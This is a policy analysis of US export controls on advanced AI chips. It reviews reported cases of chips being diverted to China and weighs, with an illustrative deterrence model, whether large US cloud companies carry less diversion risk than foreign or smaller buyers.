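# Licensing AI chip exports to US cloud companies abroad and to foreign buyers: effects on diversion risk

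## How does the United States control AI chip exports, and what counts as diversion?

The United States controls AI chip exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. AI chips are advanced data-center accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, that companies use to train and run large AI models. BIS has restricted their export since October 2022, chiefly to keep them from China. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives military reasons for this, saying that China uses such chips in military planning and logistics, in electronic warfare, and in calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

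In the ordinary sense, a chip is diverted when it moves to a place or an owner that the rules do not allow. The risk depends heavily on who buys the chip, and since November 2026 BIS has treated some buyers differently based on whether they are American.

### Licenses, and when a company needs one

Most goods can be exported from the United States without government approval. A *license requirement* is a provision of the EAR that bars a transaction until BIS approves it. A *license* is that approval. A *license exception* is a standing permission in the regulations that lets a company export without applying for a license if it meets certain conditions.

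The effect of a license requirement depends on the review policy, which is how BIS approaches applications. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but kept the license requirement. Needing a license can therefore mean near-certain refusal or just some paperwork and a wait, so nobody can judge a proposal to license foreign buyers without knowing which review policy would apply.

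The requirements apply to more than shipments from the United States. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an *export* as a shipment out of the United States, a *reexport* as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an *in-country transfer* as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. Sending a server from California to a data center in Malaysia is an export, and trucking it on to Thailand is a reexport. If the owner instead sells the server to another firm in Malaysia or puts it to a different end use there, that is an in-country transfer, even if the server stays where it is. A chip that passes through Singapore on its way to China counts as an export to China.

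The rules can follow a chip like this because the EAR cover all items of US origin "wherever located". They also cover certain foreign-made goods that contain controlled US parts or derive directly from US technology, which matters because factories in Taiwan make most of the AI chips that American firms design. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, describes the controls as applying to the hardware "in perpetuity". Even a chip's third owner, who may never have dealt with an American, has to check whether reselling it requires a license. Each new move of a covered chip needs a license only if a specific provision requires one.

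### Which chips count

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Halving the length roughly doubles the speed, so the product of the two stays about the same and a chipmaker gains nothing by quoting the speed for one format rather than another.

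For the H100, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Both figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications when enough of a model's values are zero. An earlier datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) has a footnote that the speeds are half as high without it, and TPP uses the lower, "dense" speed. The sum then runs:

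- 8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- 16-bit: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The top tier of control starts at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls in that tier if its performance density, roughly TPP per square millimeter of chip area, is 5.92 or more. BIS added the density test in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to the legal summary *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, the purpose was to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip.

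### Destination, headquarters and end use

For a chip above the threshold, three separate tests can trigger a license requirement.

Under the destination test, an exporter needs a license to ship to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Exporters also need one for Macau and for many countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS keeps for national-security and missile concerns. On November 19, 2026, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to these destinations in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), saying they present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

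Under the headquarters test, an exporter has needed a license since November 2023 to send AI chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce a later, broader set of rules into which this requirement had been moved, which led some exporters to doubt that the requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it remained in full force, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

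The end-use test depends on what the chip will be used for. Older provisions cover weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. The November 2026 rule adds data centers that rent out a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), summed across chips. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them cross the threshold.

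A sale can pass one test and fail another. A sale of H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany passes the destination test but fails the headquarters test. A sale of the same chips to a German cloud company passes both, but it fails the end-use test if the seller knows that the cloud company will rent a thousand of them to the Chinese company. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a license regardless of the results of these tests.

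### What a seller has to know

To apply the destination test, a seller needs to know little more than which country the chips are going to. The other two tests depend on facts that the buyer knows and may prefer to hide, so how well they work depends heavily on how much the seller must find out.

Most export violations carry strict liability, as Greenberg Traurig notes, so a company that ships without a necessary license has broken the rules whether or not it meant to. End-use provisions usually apply only when the seller has "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable as well as certainty. It is also a violation to go ahead with any transaction knowing that someone has broken the rules or is about to.

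Under *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, a supplement to the EAR, a seller should first look for red flags, which are abnormal circumstances such as a customer with no business background or a freight forwarder as the final destination. If there are none, the seller may rely on what the customer has told it, unless a provision expressly demands more. If there are any, the seller has to inquire, and it can go ahead with the sale if it gets a satisfactory explanation. Otherwise it should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, because going ahead risks a later finding that it had knowledge all along. The seller may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff not to let customers discuss where the goods are going.

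BIS published a further list of red flags for AI chips in May 2025. Some are specific, such as a data center that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and floor space to run the servers, a customer that will not disclose where its ultimate parent is headquartered, or a cloud company that cannot confirm its users are not Chinese. The first two on the list are much broader. They cover any customer that received no AI chips before October 2022, and any customer that did but has since received many more. Together they describe nearly everyone who now buys AI chips in volume, including the largest American cloud companies, so a seller learns little from either one alone.

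Exporters of AI chips are also less free to accept a customer's word by default. BIS's November 2026 rule requires exporters and data centers to investigate direct and indirect ownership by persons in D:5 countries or Macau as part of complying with the new end-use control.

### From designer to data center

NVIDIA, which designs the H100 chip, sells some directly to end customers. Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE sell others inside finished machines, and the rest pass through distributors and resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, which rarely deal with end customers. They sell through smaller resellers scattered around the world, so a chip may be sold three or four times before it reaches the data center.

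Each company is primarily responsible for its own transaction. The firm that ships the chip out of the United States must determine whether it needs a license and, if so, obtain one. A foreign firm that ships the chip onward has the same duty for the reexport. Companies have much less liability for what happens further down the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald explain that NVIDIA and the server builders are not responsible for a diversion by a distributor or reseller unless they had knowledge that the reseller meant to divert.

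The reseller is liable wherever it is located. BIS can impose civil penalties on it unilaterally, but for a criminal case the Justice Department must obtain an indictment and extradition. US investigators can easily reach the large companies at the top of the chain, but those companies are not liable after a sale that looked legitimate. The company with the most legal exposure may be a small foreign firm whose records US investigators cannot get without another government's help.

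A data center operator also commits a violation if it knowingly buys chips that someone exported without a required license, even if the chips were already abroad when it bought them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that operators that only house a tenant's servers may be liable too. The firm puts the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the maximum criminal penalty at $1 million and 20 years in prison. BIS can also cut a company off from US goods, which is probably the more serious threat to a foreign firm with few American assets.

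### Who buys AI chips

A hyperscaler is one of the few very large cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, that run data centers worldwide. A neocloud is a smaller and usually newer company that buys AI chips mainly to rent them out, such as CoreWeave in the United States or Nebius in Amsterdam. A national champion is a company that a government backs to build up its country's AI capacity, such as G42 in the United Arab Emirates. A trading company buys chips to resell and doesn't run them itself.

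A cloud company of any size should have a building with a power supply, which a seller can send someone to inspect. A trading company has no such building, so the seller must check the trading company's customer instead, and may get only that customer's name.

None of these categories corresponds exactly to nationality, and a foreign buyer is not necessarily unvetted. A company headquartered outside the United States is an unvetted foreign buyer if no government or accredited auditor has examined its ownership, customers and security. A foreign neocloud that passes such an examination is no longer unvetted, but a rule based on headquarters would treat it no differently than before.

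### Physical diversion, concealed ownership and remote access

People often use "diversion" for problems that differ in law and call for different checks. The literal case is physical diversion, as when a reseller in Malaysia ships its servers to Shenzhen without a license. An inspector who goes to count the servers should find them missing.

With concealed ownership, the chips stay at the location listed in the export papers, but the buyer hides who owns it. For example, the buyer might be a data-center company in Singapore whose ultimate parent, two holding companies up, is headquartered in Beijing. Selling to that company without a license breaks the headquarters rule. Corporate filings might reveal the violation, but counting the chips and checking their serial numbers will not.

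With remote access, a Chinese company uses the chips over a network as a cloud customer, and the chips' location and owner can both match what was declared. BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and the November 2026 rule narrows that position without discarding it, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Evidence of remote access is in the cloud company's customer records. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat checking a chip's location, its user and its use as separate tasks.

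If a cloud company has its headquarters in the United States, that largely settles who owns it. Whether the chips stay in the building depends on the company's security and inventory controls, and who logs in depends on how well it checks its customers. In five countries, BIS nonetheless exempts recipients from the new destination requirement, subject to reporting, if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Foreign companies in the same countries have to apply for a license. The United States could keep sorting buyers by headquarters, with easy exports for its own large cloud companies and licenses for foreign firms, or it could set the same conditions on ownership, security and customers for both.

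## How have chips been diverted to China, and through which buyers?

In most known cases, a company outside China buys servers after telling the seller that it will use them itself or rent them out, and then someone ships them to China. The alleged buyers include small American trading companies, a Singapore technology group and a Southeast Asian company that US prosecutors have not named. The strength of the evidence varies widely. One defendant has pleaded guilty and others face charges, but investigators were still looking into the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, whose case involves the most money, in late November 2026.

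### American trading companies

The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in the best-established case, which began in Texas. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million of the money came from China.

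In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people in connection with 400 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, that allegedly went to China through third countries between October 2024 and January 2025. The buyer was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that, according to the indictment, had never handled any real estate despite its name.

Both companies were headquartered in the United States. A seller needs no export license to deliver servers to an address in Texas, so the first sale looked like ordinary domestic business. These firms were tiny and unlike hyperscalers, but a test based only on headquarters would treat Janford Realtor the same as Microsoft.

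These cases are part of a larger group of prosecutions. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports charges against seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

### The Super Micro indictment

Most of those billions come from one case. On March 19, 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro, a server builder in San Jose, California. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was its general manager in Taiwan. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reported that the servers in the case held H200 and B200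 chips.

Prosecutors allege that from 2024 the three men sold about $2.5 billion of equipment to a Southeast Asian company identified in court papers as "Company-1". Chen reports in the trade paper Digitimes that prosecutors regard the company as a middleman. The servers allegedly went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, according to passages of the indictment quoted by CFO Dive.

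According to Converge Digest, the indictment puts the value of the servers bought in 2024 and 2025 at about $2.5 billion. Prosecutors say that about $510 million of these servers, assembled in the US, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. If the allegations are true, the total diverted is probably well above $510 million, since a middleman set up for this purpose had little reason to stop after three weeks, but it is no more than $2.5 billion. News accounts often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. A Reuters report by Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, for example, describes charges of helping to smuggle at least that much.

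According to the indictment, the defendants also used thousands of non-working replicas to stand in for the real servers when Super Micro's compliance team came to inspect, and used similar deception to pass a Commerce Department inspection. If so, the checks that an exporter and a regulator would most naturally rely on both failed, at least for a time.

As of March 2026, authorities had arrested Liaw and Sun, and Chang was a fugitive. Liaw has left Super Micro's board (Bloomberg Government, *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. Prosecutors referred to it only as a "U.S. manufacturer", and the company said it had cooperated with investigators.

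The allegations matter for export policy because BIS's know-your-customer guidance assumes that the seller wants to know who the customer is. The guidance gives much less protection if a senior executive who handles sales is helping the customer hide its identity, as prosecutors allege happened at Super Micro despite its US headquarters. Super Micro was selling servers rather than running them, so the case is not direct evidence about cloud companies.

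### The 917 servers in Singapore

Singapore has its own prosecution, which started with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia and possibly on to an unknown destination. Police filed the first charges in February 2025. By November 13, 2026, they had charged five people and six companies.

*Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) describes a Singapore case centered on the Aperia Group, three local technology companies including Aperia Cloud Services (II). Between November 2023 and February 2025, three Aperia executives allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was ordering, which police say was false. Police have also charged Li Ming, a Chinese national who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. In November 2023, he allegedly told Super Micro that this company would hold the servers and lease them to others. Police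 froze a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million in bank funds, together roughly US$43 million.

The newest charges cover 917 servers that two other companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, allegedly acquired from Aperia International in 41 transactions. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates the transactions to between May 2024 and February 2025. Shi Bingzhe, a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, faces one charge for each transaction. Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The first four defendants had not entered pleas when *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026) appeared in July.

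Singapore's charges all concern lies to suppliers, not breaches of US export law, so prosecutors presumably do not have to show that any server reached China. The servers' route is publicly known only as far as Malaysia. The case is therefore weaker evidence of diversion to China than press coverage usually suggests, but it is better evidence of how a reseller gets chips. The defendants allegedly told suppliers, falsely, that the buyer would keep the servers and use them or rent them out, which is also what an honest neocloud tells its suppliers.

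### Megaspeed

Megaspeed raises the same problem with far more money involved. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) traces the company to 2015, when it was called 7Road International. Tom's Hardware describes 7Road as a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. According to other accounts, Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who became Megaspeed's chief executive, founded the company in 2023. Megaspeed grew into NVIDIA's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

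#### What the investigators have done

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

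The public heard little about this until November 2026, when reports of a relationship between Alice Huang and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led him to resign for 11 days. Some US authorities suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Reuters could not verify this, and China calls it groundless. On November 23, BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The six include Speedmatrix, which is Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

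The US blacklisted Megaspeed about two years after the investigation opened, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among those who complained about the delay. He also asked whether NVIDIA had made a robust effort to avoid selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

BIS can add a company to the Entity List based on the risk of diversion, so it did not have to find that any of the seven companies had already diverted AI chips. Its filing, quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), refers to a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of the chips.

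Investigators elsewhere have not made such a finding either. Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) adds that Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking with customs whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that the ministry has never cleared either company.

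Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it complies with US export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. In CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), the company also says it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

#### The contracts

The most detailed evidence comes from Megaspeed's internal files. Reuters reviewed records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion on paper. The total overstates the business because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, and Reuters could not establish which deals went through. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest deals.

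On the buying side, Speedmatrix recorded these orders from Aivres Systems, a server maker:

- $578 million for 2,362 servers with H100 chips, and $265 million for another 1,088
- $547 million for 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and about $199 million for another 818
- $804 million for 249 computing modules with the GB300, from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, and $136 million for components to go with them

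Aivres is based in California but has ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023. The GB300 order is dated July 2025, a month after NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed. If Aivres delivered the order, Megaspeed still got NVIDIA chips despite that decision. NVIDIA now says it is completing due diligence on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

Megaspeed's main customer was Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. Two entries in its records from March 2025 list $2.12 billion for 615 Blackwell modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, under an agreement to supply computing power until March 2028. The Straits Times factbox describes both sums as refundable deposits, while AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) calls the second an order.

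Each of these payments comes to about $3.4 or $3.5 million per machine. Megaspeed's GB300 order works out at $3.2 million per module, or $3.8 million with the extra components, so if the machines were similar, Apex was putting down roughly the full price of the hardware. The quantities in another deal also match: an agreement among the Alibaba entries covers 2,248 computing modules, exactly the number of H200 servers in one of the orders from Aivres. Megaspeed appears to have been buying specific machines for a specific Chinese customer, with that customer's money.

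This arrangement would not be physical diversion. The records show no hardware reaching China, and they do not show who used the computing power. At the time, Chinese companies could in many cases lawfully rent chips abroad. But if Apex had bought the same machines itself, the seller would have needed a license, because Alibaba has its headquarters in China. The arrangement could have given Alibaba most of the benefits of ownership while Megaspeed remained the buyer listed on the purchase orders. Alibaba disputes the blacklisting of Apex and says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

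The files also contain some evidence that Megaspeed was more than a shell company. In May 2025 it agreed to take 96 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia for seven years. The deal cost $897 million and required a $300 million bank guarantee. A second deal, for 100 megawatts, was at the proposal stage in August. A company that only meant to forward servers to China would not need data center capacity. But Megaspeed could have run real data centers and also diverted some servers, and only a count of the chips would show whether it did.

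#### The rack in Shanghai

There is direct evidence that Blackwell hardware reached China, but not of how it got there. On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported, based on loan papers, that two Chinese companies had installed it at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and its lender's filing gave the rack's serial number. Shanghai Kezhan listed a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200s when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

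A rack of this kind holds 72 of the chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive once claimed such machines were too big to smuggle.

Bloomberg's reporters looked up the serial number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, of Taiwan, had built the rack. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, reports that Gigabyte declined to name the rack's first customer and said it complies with the law. The reporters traced the rack no further. Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The filings are good evidence that controlled chips reached Shanghai, but much weaker evidence that Megaspeed sent them.

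The rack came to light because its owner took out a bank loan against it and put its serial number in a filing for Chinese regulators, which suggests the owner was not trying hard to hide it. An owner who never borrowed against a rack would leave no such record, so there may be many more like it.

### How many chips in total?

Nobody has a count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The best-known estimate is between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of 140,000. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They inferred it from indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals, so the range is wide and the median is only a rough guess.

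The court cases offer a rough check on the scale. Megaspeed's records price an H200 server at about $243,000 ($547 million divided by 2,248), and a standard server of this type holds eight chips. At that price:

- $510 million buys about 2,100 servers, or 17,000 chips
- $2.5 billion buys about 10,300 servers, or 82,000 chips

These estimates are probably too high, because some of the servers in the Super Micro case had B200s, which cost more. The 917 servers in Singapore would contain about 7,300 chips if each held eight, though police have not said what was in them.

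So one alleged operation may have moved more chips in three weeks of 2025 than the low end of the estimate for all of 2024. Smuggling may have grown between the two years, but a 2024 figure near 10,000 is still hard to believe. The cases are much weaker evidence about the high end. The servers in the Super Micro and Singapore cases would together hold about 90,000 chips, spread over more than a year. That is still below the median estimate for 2024, so either most smuggling goes undetected or the median is too high.

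Chip counts also become less informative over time. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips has far more computing power than 72 A100s, so smugglers could deliver more of it with fewer chips.

### The cases by kind of buyer

The table sorts the cases by who bought or held the chips. The labels are approximate because Company-1 remains unnamed and both Aperia and Megaspeed presented themselves to suppliers as users of the servers.

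| Kind of buyer | Case | Amount and dates | Destination | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trading company | Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million, including attempted exports, October 2024 to May 2025 | China | Guilty plea, October 2025 |
| US front company (alleged) | Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100 chips, October 2024 to January 2025 | China, through third countries (alleged) | Charges, November 2025 |
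| Southeast Asian middleman (alleged) | Company-1, in the Super Micro case | About $2.5 billion bought in 2024 and 2025, with $510 million allegedly diverted in a few weeks | China, through Taiwan and Southeast Asia (alleged) | Charges against three people, March 2026 |
| Technology group with a cloud company | Aperia Group, Singapore | 917 servers resold, May 2024 to February 2025 (alleged) | Malaysia, then unknown | Fraud charges in Singapore |
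| Supposed server-leasing company | Luxuriate Your Life, Singapore | Purchases from Super Micro, November 2023 | Not public | Fraud charges in Singapore |
| Neocloud | Megaspeed, Singapore | $13.3 billion in recorded deals, with overlaps, 2024 and 2025 | No transfer to China shown | Entity List; investigations in three countries |
| Chinese companies | Shuoyao and Kezhan, Shanghai | One GB300 rack, one GB200 server and 32 H200 servers | Shanghai | Route unknown |
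| National champion | None of these cases | | | |
| Hyperscaler | None of these cases | | | |

None of these cases involves chips taken from a data center that a hyperscaler runs. The table can't establish that hyperscalers are safe and that smaller foreign companies are not, though that may well be true.

The first difficulty is that it lists only what someone detected. The number of diverted chips that investigators find in any class of buyer depends on three quantities:

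detected diversions = chips held × share diverted × chance of detection

Policymakers want to know what share of each type of buyer's chips is diverted, but the known cases give only a rough count of the diverted chips that investigators found. Suppose one type of buyer holds a million chips, another holds 50,000, and investigators find 5,000 diverted chips in each group. If diversion was equally likely to be detected in both, the second group is twenty times as risky per chip, even though a table of cases would show the same count for each. If detection was twice as likely in the second group, that group is only ten times as risky.

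Investigators scrutinize some companies more than others. Commerce found Megaspeed by monitoring for suspicious activity, Singapore acted on a tip, and Bloomberg followed loan filings at a site already linked to a scandal. These methods are more likely to catch companies that already look odd or have made enemies. A hyperscaler that lost a few hundred chips from a large stock might discover the loss itself and deal with it privately. But large losses would be hard to keep quiet, because a hyperscaler has many employees who could report a theft and a reputation to lose. The absence of a hyperscaler scandal on the scale of the Super Micro case is therefore some evidence that hyperscalers have avoided large losses, but little evidence that they have avoided small ones.

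The same applies to geography. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand recur in the cases, and all three are on BIS's November 2026 list of high-risk countries. Indonesia appears only as a location for some of Megaspeed's projects, and none of the cases involves chips routed through Brazil. BIS may have unpublished intelligence about both countries.

To compare classes of buyer fairly, BIS would need to know how many chips each class holds and inspect a random sample of sites in each. It would also have to count the inspections that found every chip in place, which rarely make the news.

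## Is a large US cloud company less likely to lose its chips?

A hyperscaler is probably much less likely than a small trading company to resell its chips to China, because it has far more to lose. The known cases cannot prove this, so the argument rests mainly on incentives. The argument is weaker for chips that are stolen by staff, retired by the company, or held for it by a partner. Even if hyperscalers are safer, favoring them reduces total diversion only to the extent that smugglers can't find other suppliers.

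### Why a hyperscaler would keep its chips

A hyperscaler buys AI chips to run in its data centers and charges customers to use them, so it rarely has a reason to ship a server after installing it. A reseller ships servers routinely, so one more shipment attracts little attention. *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling, found that every known diversion scheme went through middlemen. It lists a dozen alleged diverters, none of which is a hyperscaler.

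Large cloud companies also have the staff to keep track of what they own. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the RAND Corporation, predicted in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, that hyperscalers would meet government security conditions much more easily than small cloud companies. They have money, lawyers and large teams, and they already hold the certification the US government requires of its own cloud suppliers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, says that both hyperscalers and neoclouds have established compliance and monitoring systems, whether they are American or from one of 18 allied countries and territories.

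An inspector can confirm that the right chips are in a building only with a list of which chips should be there, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. The EAR's ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, so a hyperscaler that keeps them does so mostly for its own purposes, such as billing and repairs. Megaspeed's numbers were much harder to reconcile. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA's survey of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted, but allows that none were.

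If chips do go missing, a hyperscaler's records, managers and assets are within easy reach of US investigators, unlike those of most foreign resellers.

Fedasiuk (2025), in *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership*, drew a policy conclusion from arguments like these. He was defending the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have let "trusted" US companies send chips to their own data centers abroad without the usual licenses. To qualify, a company would have to:

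- secure its data centers against theft and hacking
- keep any owner from a "country of concern" to 10 percent or less
- keep most of its computing power in the United States
- submit to annual audits

Fedasiuk writes that American data center companies are "mostly doing already" what the bill requires. He may well be right, but he gives no figures on how many chips they lose. A Dutch or Japanese company could meet every condition on the list except the third.

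### Comparing the gain with the risk

A company that holds AI chips has no financial reason to divert them if

p × (F + L) > G

where p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty it would actually pay, L is the profit it would lose on future business, and G is its profit from reselling the chips.

Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one of its cases, chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million, and in another, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million. If a company paid $25 million in total for 100 servers, about the price Megaspeed's records imply for H200 servers, it would make $25 million by selling them at double that price.

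The chance of being caught is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's median guess is that authorities and journalists detect about 25 percent of diverted computing power, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. It based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The table uses 25 percent for everyone, although the true chance surely varies between companies.

The $50 million penalty is the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the transaction. The shell company can pay only $1 million because it has no other assets. The figures for future profits are invented, so the table is only an illustration.

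| | Hyperscaler | Established neocloud | Shell company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale gain (G) | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Penalty actually paid (F) | $50 million | $50 million | $1 million |
| Lost future profit (L) | $5 billion | $300 million | None |
| Chance of being caught (p) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expected loss, p × (F + L) | $1.26 billion | $87.5 million | $0.25 million |
| Lowest chance of being caught that deters | 0.5% | 7% | No chance is high enough |

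The hyperscaler's expected loss is about fifty times its gain, so it should be deterred even if the chance of being caught is only one in 200. The shell company would come out ahead even if it was certain to be caught, as long as it was paid first. Fines therefore won't deter it, though inspections can still stop a shipment, and the threat of prison may deter its owners if a court can reach them. With a 25 percent chance of being caught, the shell company would be deterred only by a deposit of about $99 million, or four times the price of the servers. Few honest buyers would put up that much, so checking who the buyer is before selling makes more sense.

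An established neocloud is also deterred from diverting chips, wherever it is based. Nationality matters only indirectly, because a US company's assets are easier to seize. The size of the business matters more, and a foreign neocloud with many customer orders to fill could have much more to lose than a new company in Texas.

But the neocloud's restraint depends on how many chips it could sell at once. The resale gain grows with the number of servers, while the future business at stake stays about the same. If x is the price of the servers in millions of dollars, the gain is x and the maximum penalty is 2x, so the neocloud is deterred as long as

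0.25 × (2x + 300) > x

This holds only up to x = 150, or about 600 servers. The same calculation for the hyperscaler gives a limit of $2.5 billion, or about 10,000 servers. So a neocloud that is safe with a small order may not be safe with a very large one, particularly if its business is failing and it has little future profit to protect.

The US government might not impose a $5 billion loss on a hyperscaler, because federal agencies depend on the hyperscalers' clouds and cutting one off from new chips would hurt many customers who had done nothing wrong. But suppose a hyperscaler that gets caught has only a 5 percent chance of losing the $5 billion. Its expected loss is then 0.25 × ($50 million + $250 million), or $75 million, which is three times the $25 million gain. The true gain would also be smaller, because a hyperscaler that sold working servers would give up the rent they earn.

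So a hyperscaler's leaders are very unlikely to decide to sell chips to smugglers. Most of the remaining risk comes from people who would profit from the sale without bearing the company's losses.

### How a hyperscaler could still lose chips

A dishonest employee is the clearest example. A manager who takes $1 million to ignore diversion risks a job and perhaps prison, but it is the company that loses future business. Super Micro was based in California and had a large business to protect, so by the inequality it should have been safe. Prosecutors nonetheless allege that a senior executive helped to divert its servers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

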